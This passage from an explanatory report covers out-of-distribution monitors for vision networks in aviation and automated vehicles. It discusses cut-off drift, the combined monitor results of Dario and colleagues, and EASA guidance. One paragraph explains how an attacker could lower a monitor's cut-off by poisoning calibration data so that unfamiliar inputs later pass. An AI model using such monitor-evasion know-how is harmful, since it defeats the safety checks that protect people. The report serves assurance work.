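If the ID scores are bell-shaped and all fall by half a standard deviation, the share below the old cut-off rises from 5% to about 13%; if they fall by a full standard deviation, it rises to 26%. A new camera or an update to the classifier could cause such a fall. An update could also change the units of the score, and so change the strength of the stability bonus.

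Recalculating the cut-off takes little computation, but someone has to check that the new images are in-distribution. If a system recalibrated itself on whatever its camera recorded, OOD images could enter the calibration set and lower the cut-off. An attacker could also lower the cut-off by reducing the scores of ordinary images during calibration, so that the monitor later accepts more unfamiliar ones.

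### Monitors in realistic systems

Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on aircraft landing, a task closer to real use. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and orientation were within the planned limits, the second checked the image properties described above, and the third checked whether the network's outputs were in the range seen for correct detections during training. The third is the most similar to a post-hoc OOD detector. The table converts the results on ordinary test images into counts per 10,000 images, about 2,020 of which led to errors.

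| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and orientation | 460 | 1,560 | 1,590 |
| Image properties | 410 | 1,610 | 1,500 |
| Network outputs | 400 | 1,620 | 660 |
| All three | 970 | 1,050 | 3,110 |

The three monitors mostly caught different errors, so combining them more than doubled the number caught. But their false rejections also added up, and together they still missed more than half of the errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that a system that rejects so many correct results is not ready for safety-critical use. Their tests used a small network and a strict definition of an error, and did not include attacks.

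Tests of the whole chain from alarm to fallback are less advanced. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes two monitors for automated vehicles, one that checks for disagreement between perception models and one that checks for unknown scenes. Both worked in a first qualitative evaluation, but the researchers had not yet validated the automatic switch to the fallback. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats OOD detection as one part of monitoring, alongside checks on the sensors, data flow, and the model's speed and outputs.

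### What regulators ask for

Aviation has some of the most detailed guidance on such monitors. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) suggests that authorities ask how an operator will detect and manage declining performance, changes in the data, cyber threats and unexpected behaviour after deployment. It also suggests asking whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions. The paper doesn't prescribe a detection method or a maximum false alarm rate.

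*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) explains that EASA's guidance distinguishes monitoring a model's input, its output and its internal representation of the situation. The paper classes ensemble-based OOD detection as output monitoring and argues that monitors for the internal representation are still missing. An image can look normal and produce a confident output even though the network has not detected the features it needs to answer correctly.

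Much of this guidance is not yet binding. EASA describes the 2024 edition of its concept paper on machine learning as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance. In June 2026, EASA opened a ten-week consultation on the next edition, which also covers systems that operate with little or no human intervention.

In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU AI Act. That section sets requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A smoothed detector's results under PGD attacks would be relevant evidence on robustness, but they would cover only one kind of cyber threat and no ordinary changes in weather or equipment.

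EASA also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests asking whether the person's expected role is realistic. If ROSS is set to the threshold that catches 95% of OOD images, a reviewer would have to check about 49 alarms to find a real one, even without an attack.
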